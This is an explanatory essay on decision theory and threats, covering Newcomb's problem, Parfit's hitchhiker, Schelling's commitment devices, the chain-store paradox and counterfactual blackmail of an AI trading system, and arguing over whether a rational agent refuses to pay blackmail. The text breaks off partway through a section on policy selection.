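# Newcomb-like problems and the case for refusing to reward threats

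## What do Newcomb's problem and Parfit's hitchhiker have to do with threats?

A threat is a declaration by one party, the threatener, that it will harm another, the victim, unless the victim meets a demand. The threatener wants the demand met and usually gains nothing from the harm itself, so it has little reason to threaten anyone it expects to refuse. A blackmailer therefore benefits from finding out beforehand how a victim is likely to respond, and may not threaten someone who is known never to pay.

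By the time the victim decides whether to give in, the threatener has already acted on a forecast of her decision. Decision theorists, who study how an agent ought to choose given what she wants and believes, call a choice a Newcomb-like problem if someone has acted, or will act, on a prediction of it. Philosophers have argued over the original example, Newcomb's problem, since 1969. Some decision theorists conclude from it that a rational agent refuses to give in to threats, even when giving in would be better for her once the threat has been made. Their argument starts from two thought experiments that don't involve threats.

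### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and Nozick (1969) introduced it to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor has already studied her, and he put the million in box B if and only if he predicted that she would take only box B. The contents of the boxes are now fixed. Nozick asked his readers only to have "enormous confidence" in the predictor. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, make him right 99% of the time, which makes the expected payoffs easy to calculate.

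The predictor in Newcomb's problem can work from ordinary evidence. Barnett's *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action* reproduces a version by the philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel in which the predictor is a rich psychologist who uses evidence such as the agent's childhood or her answers to an inkblot test. On a Friday, he pays $1,000,000 into her bank account if he thinks she will turn down a $1,000 bill, and nothing if he thinks she will take it. The following Monday, he stops her and offers her the bill. She has watched him do this with two hundred people, half of whom took the bill, and he misjudged one of them.

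With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the expected values are:

- one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

Taking one box would have the higher expected value even if the predictor were far less accurate. If he is equally reliable about people who take one box and people who take both, his accuracy only has to exceed 50.05%. The million is a thousand times the amount in box A, so one-boxers do better on average if their chance of finding the million is more than 0.1 percentage points higher than two-boxers' chance.

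The case for taking both boxes rests on dominance, the principle that if one act turns out better than another in every state the world might be in, one should choose the better act. If box B is full, taking both boxes brings $1,001,000 and taking only box B brings $1,000,000. If box B is empty, taking both brings $1,000 and taking only box B brings nothing. The chooser is $1,000 better off with both boxes either way, and nothing she does now will change what is in box B. A friend who could see inside it would want her to take both, whatever he saw.

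Nozick found that the people he asked were almost evenly split, and many on each side thought the other side was silly. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39.0% chose both boxes and 31.2% chose one, according to the Wikipedia article *Newcomb's problem*. Sjölander (2026) writes in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* that decades of debate have not produced a consensus.

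One-boxers ask two-boxers why they aren't rich if they are so clever, a taunt that Lewis used as the title of *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981). Lewis, a two-boxer, replied that nobody had ever given him a choice about the million. It was already missing when he chose, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He thought a good enough predictor could reward any kind of irrationality, and he asked whether one-boxers must at least grant that. He concluded with regret that they need not. Suppose a predictor announces that he will leave a million for anyone about to make a choice that one-boxers consider irrational. The announcement gives that choice the best prospects by the one-boxers' own reckoning, which makes it rational, so the story contradicts itself. Lewis called the result a standoff.

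Yudkowsky and Soares defend one-boxing by arguing that Newcomb's problem is fair. They concede that one can invent a predictor who rewards a bad method of choosing, such as one who pays only people who always pick the option that comes first in the alphabet. But Newcomb's predictor responds only to what the agent will do, whatever method the agent uses to decide, so anyone can collect the million by predictably taking one box. A two-boxer can accept this and still say that, because the boxes are already filled, the one-boxer gives up $1,000 and gains nothing in return.

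### Four ways to imagine choosing otherwise

Everyone in this debate agrees that a rational agent maximizes expected utility, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. According to Barnett, they disagree about what the agent should hold fixed when she compares acts. She will perform only one of them, so she has to imagine the others and decide how much else in the world to imagine changing with each.

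Under **causal decision theory (CDT)**, an agent chooses the act whose causal effects, given what she now knows, have the highest expected value. When she imagines acting otherwise, she changes the act and whatever it would cause, and holds everything else fixed. That includes the prediction, because it was made in the past. So whatever probability she gives to box B being full, taking both boxes has an expected value $1,000 higher than taking only box B.

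Under **evidential decision theory (EDT)**, an agent chooses the act that would be the best news, meaning the act with the highest expected value conditional on her doing it. She holds fixed only what she has already observed. Anything else correlated with her act can vary with it, even if the act doesn't cause it. She takes one box in Newcomb's problem because learning that she had done so would be excellent news, since people who take one box are nearly always rich.

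Under **functional decision theory (FDT)**, an agent chooses as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure wherever it is run or predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed the theory and explain it with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both compute 6288 + 1048 and show 7336. Neither causes the other's result, yet nobody would imagine one giving a different sum while the other stayed the same. They call this link subjunctive dependence, and they think it also holds between an agent's decision and a good prediction of it. When an FDT agent considers a different act, she therefore supposes that the prediction changes too, and holds fixed whatever does not depend on her procedure. Formally, FDT is CDT with the intervention moved from the act to the output of the procedure.

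An **updateless** agent picks the policy that looks best before she observes anything, then follows it whatever she observes. A policy is a rule that fixes what she does for each thing she might see. When she compares policies, she does not hold even her own observations fixed, since a different policy might have led her to observe something else. Yudkowsky and Soares say that their preferred version of FDT also ranges over policies, but the idea is not unique to FDT. Barnett accepts the causal account of what depends on what, rejects its verdict in Newcomb's problem, and builds a policy-based causal theory in which the agent declines to condition on certain observations.

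EDT and FDT agree about the opaque box, and it takes another case to pull them apart. In the smoking lesion problem a lesion makes people fond of smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. An EDT agent refrains, since smoking would be bad news about her health. CDT and FDT agents smoke. A lesion does not model anyone's reasoning, so an FDT agent has no ground for imagining it gone when she imagines refraining. (Yudkowsky and Soares themselves think the problem badly confused and advise philosophers to drop it, but it does bring out which correlations an FDT agent ignores.)

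FDT also offers a reply to the dominance argument. Yudkowsky and Soares say that comparing the two acts while holding the prediction fixed is like imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for a sum that equals 7336. They also argue that each theory has its own notion of dominance, so dominance cannot settle which theory is right. Their reply depends on the notion of subjunctive dependence, but they admit that they have no general method for working out what depends on the output of a decision procedure. They call this perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT.

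### The same boxes, both transparent

Gary Drescher, a researcher in artificial intelligence, proposed a variant in which the agent's position is closer to that of someone who has already received a threat. Both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts the million in box B if and only if he foresees that the agent would leave box A behind if she saw both boxes full. She sees that both are full and must decide whether to leave the $1,000 in box A.

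Most people who consider the case say no. A CDT agent compares $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 and takes both boxes. An EDT agent now does the same, because she can already see the million and leaving the $1,000 would give her no further evidence that it is there. A predictor can work this out, so agents of both kinds nearly always find box B empty, and the taunt about riches applies to evidential decision theorists too.

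An FDT agent leaves the $1,000 behind. She treats her decision as the output of a procedure for the case "both boxes are full", which the predictor consulted before filling the boxes. If the procedure outputs "take one", she has a 99% chance of getting the million and a 1% chance of finding box B empty and taking the $1,000 from box A. If it outputs "take both", she has a 99% chance of finding box B empty and leaving with $1,000, and a 1% chance of getting $1,001,000 because the predictor erred.

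- "take one when both are full": 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010
- "take both when both are full": 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

The last step is difficult because she can see the million dollars, yet she evaluates taking both boxes by imagining a situation in which the money is probably not there. An updateless agent makes the same choice more easily, because she reasons throughout as if she had not seen whether the million was there.

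Yudkowsky and Soares give several reasons for leaving the $1,000. CDT and EDT agents who knew in advance that they would face the transparent boxes would pay to precommit, which means taking a step beforehand that makes the later act unavoidable or penalises departing from it. An EDT agent would even pay for a blindfold to avoid learning what box B contains, and it seems strange for a rational agent to expect harm from accurate information. But Yudkowsky and Soares say they rely mostly on the fact that agents who leave the $1,000 end up with more. This is the same taunt as before, and readers who shared Lewis's view of it will be no more persuaded when the million is visible.

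### Parfit's hitchhiker

The second thought experiment has the same structure but tends to draw the opposite reaction. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, used it to test the Self-interest Theory, according to which each person's one supremely rational aim is that his own life go as well as possible for him. A man's car breaks down at midnight in the desert. The only other driver for miles stops, and he offers her a large reward to take him home. He has no money on him, so he can only promise to pay when they arrive. He is also "transparent", meaning that a blush or his tone of voice gives him away whenever he lies. And he is "never self-denying", which means that he never does what he believes will be worse for him.

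Once the man is home, paying the driver will be worse for him. He knows this, and he knows that he never acts against his own interest, so he knows he would break his promise to pay. The driver can tell, so she leaves, and he spends the night in the desert. He would have done better as a trustworthy person who keeps promises even against his own interest.

Parfit argued that the man cannot solve his problem by deciding now to keep the promise, even though deciding this would be good for him. He cannot decide to do what he knows he will not do. To make that decision, he would have to believe he is capable of acting against his interest, and Parfit's description of him rules this out.

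Later writers raised the stakes. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the traveller will die if the driver leaves her, a loss equivalent to $1,000,000. The driver wants $1,000 from a cash machine in town, cannot enforce payment, and detects lies with 99% accuracy. In *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, Yudkowsky (2016) makes the driver Paul Ekman, a psychologist known for his work on facial expressions, and makes both parties perfectly selfish. He points out that the driver has an understandable motive for caring what the traveller will do in town, whereas Newcomb's predictor hands out fortunes for no apparent reason.

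An agent who chooses afresh at every step fares badly here. In town, a CDT agent keeps her money because paying can no longer cause her rescue. An EDT agent keeps hers too, because she can already see that she is safe and paying would be no further evidence of it. Either agent can foresee this in the desert. She wishes she could promise sincerely, but when the driver asks whether she will pay, her "yes" is a lie and her face shows it. She has correctly predicted that in town she will do exactly what she thinks rational, so her trouble is not weakness of will or poor foresight.

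An updateless agent has settled on the rule "when safely in town, pay", and arriving in town gives her no reason to drop it. She can say yes honestly. If rescue is worth $1,000,000 and death counts as zero, the two policies compare as follows:

- pay when in town: 0.99 × $999,000 = $989,010
- keep the money when in town: 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

Both figures are $1,000 lower than their counterparts in the transparent-box problem, so the gap between them is the same, $979,010. With these stakes, and a driver who reads honest and dishonest travellers equally well, the policy of paying does better once her accuracy is a little above 50%.

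Yet many people who would pay the driver would also take both transparent boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute this to framing. One story draws attention to the money and the other to the risk of death, and cheating the driver also means betraying someone who saved your life. They conclude that intuitions which shift so easily deserve little trust. One could equally conclude that the intuition to pay the driver comes entirely from the story's moral overtones, and that a purely selfish traveller, once in town, has no reason to pay. Parfit's view was closer to this reading. He thought it rational, for someone who can manage it, to *become* trustworthy, but he denied that this makes each act of keeping a costly promise rational by the standard of self-interest.

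### The driver and the blackmailer

A blackmailer can take the driver's place. He has found some private letters and is deciding whether to demand money for his silence. Sending the demand carries some risk for him and publishing the letters would earn him nothing, so he makes enquiries about the victim first and will send the demand only if he expects her to pay.

| | Hitchhiker | Blackmail victim |
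|---|---|---|
| Who predicts what | The driver predicts whether the traveller will pay once she is in town | The blackmailer predicts whether the victim will pay once she has his demand |
| What a policy of paying brings about | A ride to town, at a cost of $1,000 | A threat, and the loss of the money |
| What a policy of refusing brings about | Death in the desert | Usually no threat at all |
| What is cheapest at the moment of choice | Refusing, since the ride is over | Paying, if the demand is smaller than the harm |

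An agent who does whatever leaves her better off at the moment of choice keeps her money once she reaches town but gives in to the blackmailer. Both are bad policies when others can predict them, because a driver is more likely to rescue someone he expects to pay, and a blackmailer is more likely to threaten her. An agent who chooses the policy that will leave her best off, given that others are predicting it, pays the driver and refuses the blackmailer for the same reason. Neither a general love of keeping promises nor general stubbornness would get her both results. Yudkowsky and Soares accordingly claim that FDT agents survive the desert and also "resist extortion in blackmail dilemmas".

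The likeness has limits. The traveller who means to pay almost always does pay, and the sum is small compared with what she gets for it. The victim who means to refuse seldom has to, because the blackmailer usually leaves her alone, but if he misjudges her and sends the demand anyway, she suffers the full harm. It is easier to approve of a rule that routinely costs $1,000 than one that does no harm for years and then ruins someone's reputation. The comparison also assumes that the blackmailer's decision depends on what he expects of this particular victim. A policy of refusing does not deter someone who sends the same letter to everybody. One might also wonder whether the driver is making an offer or a threat, since she proposes to leave the traveller to die unless she is promised money. The answer depends on what the traveller could expect from the driver in the first place.

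A few pages after the desert case, Parfit described a threat under the title "Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery", after the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber orders a man to open his safe within five minutes or see his children shot one by one. Opening it is dangerous because the robber may then kill the whole family to keep them from reporting his car. Ignoring him is also dangerous because he may shoot a child to show that he means it. The man has a drug that makes people briefly but thoroughly irrational. He takes it and begs the robber to go ahead. Threats can no longer influence him, so the robber can only flee. Parfit judged it rational to take the drug and irrational to act as the man then acts. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act beforehand, it is rational to behave predictably as though one had done so, without needing anything like the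 drug. Parfit's judgment about the drugged man is incompatible with that inference.

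## Why would a rational victim pay, and how far do reputation and commitment help?

Suppose the blackmailer who found the private letters wants $10,000 for his silence. Publishing them would do the victim $100,000 of harm. Sending the demand costs him $1,000, which represents the risk of arrest, and publishing would cost him another $5,000, because the police could trace the letters to him. He first decides whether to send the demand. If he does, she pays or refuses, and if she refuses, he either publishes or lets the matter drop.

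| What happens | Blackmailer | Victim |
|---|---|---|
| He sends no demand | 0 | 0 |
| He sends it and she pays | +$9,000 | −$10,000 |
| She refuses and he drops it | −$1,000 | 0 |
| She refuses and he publishes | −$6,000 | −$100,000 |

Game theorists solve a game like this backwards, starting with the last possible choice. After a refusal, the blackmailer loses $6,000 if he publishes and $1,000 if he stays silent, so he stays silent. The victim can predict this, so she refuses. The blackmailer can predict her refusal, so he never sends the demand.

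The blackmailer can change the result by making it expensive to back down. If he first deposits $8,000 with an accomplice, who keeps the money if the victim refuses and the blackmailer doesn't publish, backing down would cost him $9,000 in all. Publishing would cost him $6,000, so he would publish. The victim would rather lose $10,000 than $100,000, and so pays. The blackmailer therefore sends the demand and clears $9,000.

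The victim has the same preferences in both games, and she would rather pay if she believes the threat. The result here depends entirely on whether the threatener would carry it out. A threat is credible if the victim has reason to expect the threatener to carry it out after she refuses.

The political scientist Frank Zagare shows the same contrast in *Perfect Deterrence Theory*, using a game between a challenger and a defender. The challenger may make a demand, which the defender concedes or resists. If the defender resists, the challenger either holds firm, which leads to conflict, or backs down. Zagare compares two versions of the game in which conflict is the defender's worst outcome. In the first, conflict is also the challenger's worst outcome, so the challenger would back down if the defender resisted. The defender would therefore resist, and the challenger makes no demand. The second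 version swaps the challenger's two worst outcomes, so that it prefers conflict to backing down. The challenger then makes its demand, and the defender concedes.

Neither party in the blackmail case has to be certain what the other will do. The victim does better by paying whenever she puts the chance of publication after a refusal above 10%. A blackmailer who is only bluffing, and loses $1,000 when he drops the matter, gains on average if more than 10% of such victims pay. One who has bound himself to publish needs more than 40% to pay, because each refusal costs him $6,000. Binding himself makes his threat more believable, but it also gives him more reason to find out what kind of victim he is dealing with.

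### Donald and Stormy

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, his critique of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, uses a blackmail case to illustrate what he calls standard lore in decision theory, that it can be better to be irrational. Donald has committed an indiscretion, and Stormy has found out and is considering blackmail. If she blackmails him, Donald would do better to pay, because refusing and exposing her would also make his indiscretion public and hurt them both. Stormy knows this, so she has every reason to blackmail him.

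If Donald were irrational, he would expose Stormy even though this would hurt him more than paying the hush money. She would leave him alone because she knows this. If she mistakenly thought he was rational, she would send the demand, he would expose her, and both would be worse off than if he had paid.

The example also removes the question of whether Stormy's threat is credible, because Donald's refusal itself brings the scandal into the open. All that matters is what he will do when she asks for money. Yudkowsky and Soares would accept this description of the incentives and reject only the word "irrational".

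### How a threatener makes himself believed

A threatener usually does need to be believed, and early theorists of threats focused on this problem. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg 1968), a lecture given in March 1959, gives the victim two choices, to resist or comply, and the threatener two, to accept a refusal or punish it. Ellsberg observed that threats are inherently implausible because carrying one out usually harms the threatener or is irrational.

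Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that a threatener has no reason to inflict the harm before the victim answers, and none afterwards, because by then the threat has already failed. He does have a reason to *bind* himself to inflict it if he expects the threat to work, since a successful threat never has to be carried out. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) reserved the word "threat" for declarations that the speaker would have no incentive to carry out. Someone who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving a warning, because he would want to call them anyway, while someone who says he will shoot is making a threat.

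The $8,000 deposit is a crude form of what Schelling called commitment. A threatener can also commit himself by staking his reputation, or by hiring an agent who is paid for carrying out the threat and bears none of the other losses. He can also pretend to want revenge so badly that he no longer cares about the damage to himself, though Schelling thought this was easiest for people who really are vengeful. For example, a man who threatens to stab himself on someone's porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot, because the threat is then easier to believe.

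Schelling takes one example from a nineteenth-century history of India. The Bhats and Charans of western India, revered as bards, carried treasure through country where a strong armed escort would not have been enough. If robbers approached, the bard threatened to wound himself and, if that failed, to kill himself or a member of his family. The robbers usually gave way because people feared the guilt of causing a bard's death. When they didn't, the bards carried out their threats, since the standing of their caste depended on it.

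Schelling concluded from such cases that a threat can be plausible even if carrying it out would hurt the threatener more than the victim, which two other game theorists, Luce and Raiffa, had denied. A driver can threaten to smash an old car with his new one, and the owner of the old car will give way if she believes him. Once the threatener has left himself no choice, the victim only has to compare what happens to her if she gives in with what happens if she refuses.

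A commitment must also be hard to undo. The accomplice with the deposit is a weak point, because the victim could offer him a little money to release the blackmailer. After a refusal, both sides would like to undo the commitment, so any loophole the victim can see makes the threat less credible. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, describes the defects of stronger devices. A system that retaliates automatically will sometimes be set off by a stray satellite. A president may say that Congress has left him no choice, but a foreign ruler used to governing alone may not believe that any legislature could do so. If the constraint is real, the result is the disaster that both sides wanted to avoid.

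### What a victim can do before the demand arrives

The victim can use the same methods. Schelling thought her best defence was to do whatever the threatener wants to prevent before he makes the threat, because he then has no reason to commit himself to retaliating. This doesn't help against a demand for money, but she can also cut off communication, since a threat can't influence someone who never receives it. A racketeer can't sell protection to a customer who is never at home, and a kidnapper can't collect a ransom from a family he can't contact. Schelling suggested a law requiring the authorities to immediately confine all of a kidnapped person's friends and relatives, though he admitted it was perhaps impractical. A milder example, from a passage of Schelling's book quoted in the review *Thomas C. Schelling’s “Strategy of Conflict”*, is a firm that hands unpaid debts to a collection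 agency and so makes itself unavailable to hear its debtors' pleas or threats.

She can also give up the power to decide. A time lock on a bank vault protects the manager, because a robber gains nothing by threatening someone who can't open it. Some trucks carry signs saying that the driver can't control the alarm or the lock. At Yale, a rule denied instructors the power to change a recorded grade, which protected them from their students. In trade talks, a government can send negotiators whose instructions cover only cheese and cars. The other side may want to threaten a punitive tariff on a third product, but the negotiators aren't allowed to discuss it.

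Or she can make paying worse than refusing. The same review quotes Schelling's remark that people are safer from blackmail if anyone who pays it is sure to suffer a heavy enough penalty. In the example with the letters, if the blackmailer has bound himself to publish, the penalty would have to exceed $90,000. A fine of $50,000 would add to the victim's loss without protecting her. Paying would cost her $60,000 in all, still less than the $100,000 she would lose by refusing, so she would pay. The blackmailer would still make his $9,000 profit and have no reason to leave her alone. A severe penalty that courts seldom impose has the same problem.

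Slantchev's lecture gives an example of how a player can gain by giving up an option. Two sides in a crisis each choose whether to escalate. If both do, each gets −5. If only one does, it gets 1 and the other gets −1. If neither does, both get 0. In the equilibrium that Slantchev finds most reasonable, each side escalates with a probability of 20% and has an expected payoff of −0.2. But if one side first destroys its own means of backing down, in full view of the other, the other side backs down, because it would get −5 by escalating and gets −1 by backing down. The side that can no longer back down then gets 1 instead of −0.2.

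But all these defences have to be in place before the threatener commits himself. Schelling writes that "it does no good to be incredulous, or out of town" when the committed threat arrives. A victim who has made herself unable to pay will then suffer the harm. Slantchev's game has the same danger, because each side gets −5 if both have burned their bridges. It can therefore matter a great deal who commits first, and a threatener has as much reason to hurry as his victim.

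### Refusing today to deter tomorrow's threats

A victim who has made no preparations may still have a reason to refuse if she expects more demands. If the blackmailer is bound to publish, refusing costs her $90,000 more than paying. If her refusal deters later blackmailers who would each have taken $10,000, it is worth the cost once it prevents more than nine demands. Few private individuals can expect that many, but an insurance company or a government may well face them. Schelling thought an insurer's threat to go to court more convincing than a private motorist's for this reason, since the insurer has a reputation to maintain for the next accident.

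A victim's answer to a threat affects his public reputation only if other people learn both what the threatener demanded and how he answered, so a secret payment does no damage. In blackmail, the demand and the answer usually stay private unless the blackmailer publishes. Sometimes, though, the victim's reputation with the blackmailer himself matters. A victim who has paid once without getting back the letters used to blackmail him has good reason to consider what the blackmailer will demand next month.

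The argument from reputation runs into trouble if everyone knows how many rounds there will be. The standard example comes from Selten (1978), in *The chain store paradox*. A fictitious chain has a branch in each of twenty towns, and in each town one local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. The rivals decide one after another and see everything that has happened before. Trockel (1986), in *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited*, sets out the payoffs for each town:

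- the rival stays out: the chain gets 5 and the rival gets 1
- the rival enters and the chain shares the market: both get 2
- the rival enters and the chain starts a price war: both get 0

The chain is in the position of a victim with twenty possible blackmailers. A rival entering the market corresponds to a blackmailer sending a demand. If the chain shares the market, that corresponds to paying, and if it starts a price war, that corresponds to refusing and taking the harm. It seems obvious that the chain should fight the first few rivals to frighten off the rest. If no rival ever entered, it would earn 100.

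In the twentieth town, though, the chain has no later rivals to deter, so if the last rival enters, the chain shares the market and takes 2 rather than 0. The last rival knows this and enters, whatever the chain did in the first nineteen towns. A price war in the nineteenth town would therefore deter nobody, so the chain shares that market as well. The same reasoning applies to the eighteenth town, and so on back to the first. All twenty rivals enter, and the chain shares every market and earns 40.

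Trockel shows how odd this result is. Suppose the chain ignores the argument and fights the first seven rivals, earning nothing, and that this keeps the next nine out. With four markets still to come, it has already earned 45, more than it could have made by sharing all twenty. Selten (1974) circulated the example in a working paper, *The Chain Store Paradox*. He did not expect well-informed players to follow the theory, and he thought that explaining their actual behavior would require a theory of limited rationality.

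In 1982 two pairs of economists, David Kreps with Robert Wilson and Paul Milgrom with John Roberts, showed that deterrence can work among fully rational players if they are slightly unsure about each other. In Trockel's simplified account of their models, the rivals think there is a small chance that the chain is of an unusual type. This type profits from price wars even in the short run in Kreps and Wilson's model, while in Milgrom and Roberts's it has no other way to respond. An ordinary chain can then benefit from acting like the unusual type, because each price war makes rivals think that type more likely, and a rival who expects a fight stays out. The first rivals foresee this and stay out, so the chain hardly ever has to fight. Rivals begin to enter only near the end, when an ordinary chain has too little left to protect.

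With Selten's payoffs, even a very small doubt can keep rivals out. A rival stays out if he thinks a price war is more likely than not. In the last town only the unusual chain would fight, so the last rival stays out only if he thinks the probability of facing that chain is above 1/2. One town earlier, a probability above 1/4 is enough, because an ordinary chain will also fight some of the time so that rivals still think it might be the unusual type. The threshold halves again with each town further from the end. If rivals initially give the unusual type a probability of only 1%, the first fourteen stay out.

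This means that a few people who would rather be ruined than pay can protect many others who would rather pay, as long as blackmailers can't tell them apart. The same effect can help a threatener. In Selten's story, the chain store threatens its rivals with a price war, and a blackmailer who has no wish to publish can likewise profit because a few others enjoy publishing.

Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, argued that each player should assign probabilities to the others' later moves, as he would with any other risk, rather than assume that everyone will follow the equilibrium. Trockel accepted that some uncertainty is realistic but wanted a solution that works when the players are fully rational and know the game exactly as Selten described it. He pointed out that the chain could just as well choose its response before knowing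 whether the rival will enter, since the choice takes effect only if he does. If the chain plans to fight and the rival stays out because he expects a fight, neither could do better by choosing differently. Trockel admitted that this is not very plausible for a single town, but argued that over twenty towns, a rival who has watched seven price wars can reasonably conclude that the chain plans to fight, without having to think it irrational.

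### Pledges never to negotiate

Governments have tried to get the benefits of reputation by announcing in advance that they won't negotiate with hostage-takers. If terrorists believe the announcement, they have nothing to gain by taking hostages. Lapan and Sandler (1988) used a simple game in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain* to work out when a government would want to bind itself this way. Sandler and Arce (2003) later described the model in *Terrorism & game theory*.

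The government first decides how much to spend on deterrence, which here means guards and other measures that make a hostage mission more likely to fail. The terrorists then decide whether to attack. If they attack, the mission may fail before they have secured anyone. If it succeeds, the government gives in or refuses. Let *f* be the chance that the mission fails and *g* the chance that the government gives in after a success. The terrorists attack if the following sum is greater than zero:

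*f* × (value of a failed mission) + (1 − *f*) × [*g* × (value of winning the demands) + (1 − *g*) × (value of a refusal)]

A pledge that the terrorists fully believe reduces *g* to zero. This stops the attack if they gain nothing from either a failed mission or a refusal. But some groups gain from publicity or martyrdom even without concessions. For them the sum can stay positive when *g* is zero, and in that case they attack even though they fully expect the government to refuse.

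When the government makes its pledge, it doesn't know whom the terrorists will seize, so it doesn't know how bad the consequences of refusing will be. If they capture someone important enough, giving in becomes the better option and the government regrets its pledge. Economists call such a policy time-inconsistent, meaning the government has good reason to adopt it and later good reason to abandon it. Parfit's traveller has the same problem when he reaches home and no longer wants to pay the driver.

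According to Sandler and Arce, the pledge works as intended under four conditions: the terrorists find it credible, the government knows in advance what it will lose by refusing, the terrorists gain only from winning their demands, and the government spends enough on deterrence to prevent missions from succeeding. They consider each condition doubtful in practice. The last is also odd, because a government that could stop every mission would never need to refuse a demand.

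Their examples show how hard it can be to keep the pledge. The Reagan administration, which publicly refused to deal with hostage-takers, traded arms in 1985 and 1986 for the release of Benjamin Weir, Lawrence Jenco and David Jacobsen. Israel took the same public position but was prepared to exchange prisoners for the schoolchildren whom terrorists seized at Maalot in May 1974. Sandler and Arce conclude that a government would need something stronger than a declaration, such as a constitutional amendment or a severe penalty for giving in. Lapan and Sandler also studied a version of the model with several periods, in which protecting its reputation gives the government another reason to refuse. It could still give in if the hostage were valuable enough to outweigh the damage to its reputation.

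### A victim who would rather refuse

Schwarz thinks that people can resist blackmail without a new decision theory. In his example, Stormy could blackmail Donald, who could be an ordinary causal decision theorist with a strong sense of pride. If Donald would rather see them both ruined than submit, he will prefer the effects of refusing. Stormy knows this, so she leaves him alone. Schwarz writes that causal agents with a vengeful streak rarely face blackmail, just like agents who follow functional decision theory.

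In the case of the letters, the victim's pride would have to be worth more than $90,000 to her. If the blackmailer misjudged her and published, she would lose her reputation and still think she had made the better choice. She would not be following a policy against her own interests, whereas Parfit's transparent man would have to do so to keep his promise.

Schwarz presents this partly as an answer to an argument from evolution. Situations like Donald's have come up often in human history, so one might expect natural selection to have favoured people who refuse, and so to have made people bad causal decision theorists. He replies that selection could have shaped what people want instead. If he were designing an agent for a world like ours, he would build a causal decision theorist who cares what happens to others. Such an agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks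 that situation practically never arises. In a reply to a reader of *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz adds that real people care about much more than money or years in prison, including their integrity, their reputation and punishing people who make unfair offers.

Pride is a good explanation of why many real victims refuse, but it has drawbacks as a general defence. A victim whose pride is worth $200,000 to her will still pay $10,000 to avoid $500,000 worth of harm, so a blackmailer with more damaging letters can still collect. A victim who hates giving in will also refuse a blackmailer who sends the same letter to everybody, though refusing him brings her only the harm. An agent who refuses only to deter threats would have no reason to refuse him.

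People also can't acquire a vengeful streak just because it would be useful. An agent who sees a threat coming might instead bind herself, which for Schwarz means turning her future self into something like an automaton that carries out the plan. He regards it as uncontroversial that anyone who can do this before a predictor looks at her should do so. Some philosophers go further and recommend binding oneself now for Newcomb problems one has no reason to expect. Schwarz objects that this could just as easily backfire, since a demon might put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only for people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's original problem. Someone who has bound herself to take one box in the original problem gets $1,000 from this demon, while a committed two-boxer gets $1,001,000. Which disposition is better depends on which demon one is more likely to meet. A reader replied that people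 often reward trustworthiness in everyday life, whereas demons like this one are rare.

Suppose a blackmailer's demand reaches a victim who did not expect it. He has bound himself to publish if she refuses, nobody else will ever learn how she answered, and she will never face another threat. She cares about her money and her good name, but not her pride. It is too late to leave town or hand the decision to someone else. Under causal decision theory, she should pay, and the blackmailer, who studied her carefully, chose her because she would. Schwarz accepts this result. He considers a version in which she can escape ruin with a single payment of $1, and says that refusing would be insane, since "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." Under Yudkowsky and Soares's theory, she should still refuse. Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its judgment from premises the other would accept.

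## How does a policy of refusal do better against someone who predicts it?

Once the victim with the private letters has received a committed blackmailer's demand, refusing costs her $90,000 more than paying. Advocates of refusal argue that she makes up this loss because people who would refuse receive fewer demands than people who would pay. Whether this saves her enough depends heavily on the size of the demand and the skill of the predictor.

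### Two threats that nobody can call off

Decision theorists have built examples in which reputation and pride play no part and the harm is certain to follow a refusal. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) gives one called counterfactual blackmail. An artificially intelligent system has made a fortune on the stock market. A researcher known for his honesty gets hold of its source code, which lets him predict perfectly what it will do. He has also written a virus that would crash the market and cost him and the system at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus stays dormant for a day, and the system can stop it only by wiring him $100 million. The researcher is very cautious and will release the virus only if he is quite sure that the system will pay.

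In Yudkowsky and Soares's mechanical blackmail problem, the demand is much smaller than the threatened harm. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and her victim. She has written a program that will publish it, at a cost of $1,000,000 to each of them, unless the victim wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. Once the program is running, she can't stop it. She predicts the victim perfectly and starts the program if and only if she expects the victim to pay.

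Suppose the victim learns that the program is running. If she follows CDT, she treats this as fixed and pays, because paying costs her $1,000 and refusing costs her $1,000,000. If she follows EDT, she also pays, because neither act gives her further evidence about whether the program is running, and losing only $1,000 is better news. The blackmailer can predict either calculation, so she starts the program. The trading system reasons the same way about $100 million and $150 million, so the researcher releases his virus.

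Yudkowsky and Soares note that both kinds of agent would pay for a chance to commit to refusing before the blackmailer makes her prediction. Soares and Fallenstein add that someone who used CDT to decide what sort of agent to build, knowing that this researcher was around, would build one that refuses. But once the virus is out, an agent using CDT would pay.

### Choosing a rule before looking

The remedy that Soares and Fallenstein propose first is policy selection, the method of an updateless agent. For the virus, there are two rules to compare:

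- "pay if the virus is out": the researcher foresees payment and releases it, and the system loses $100 million
- "refuse if the virus is out": the researcher foresees refusal and keeps it to himself, and the system loses nothing

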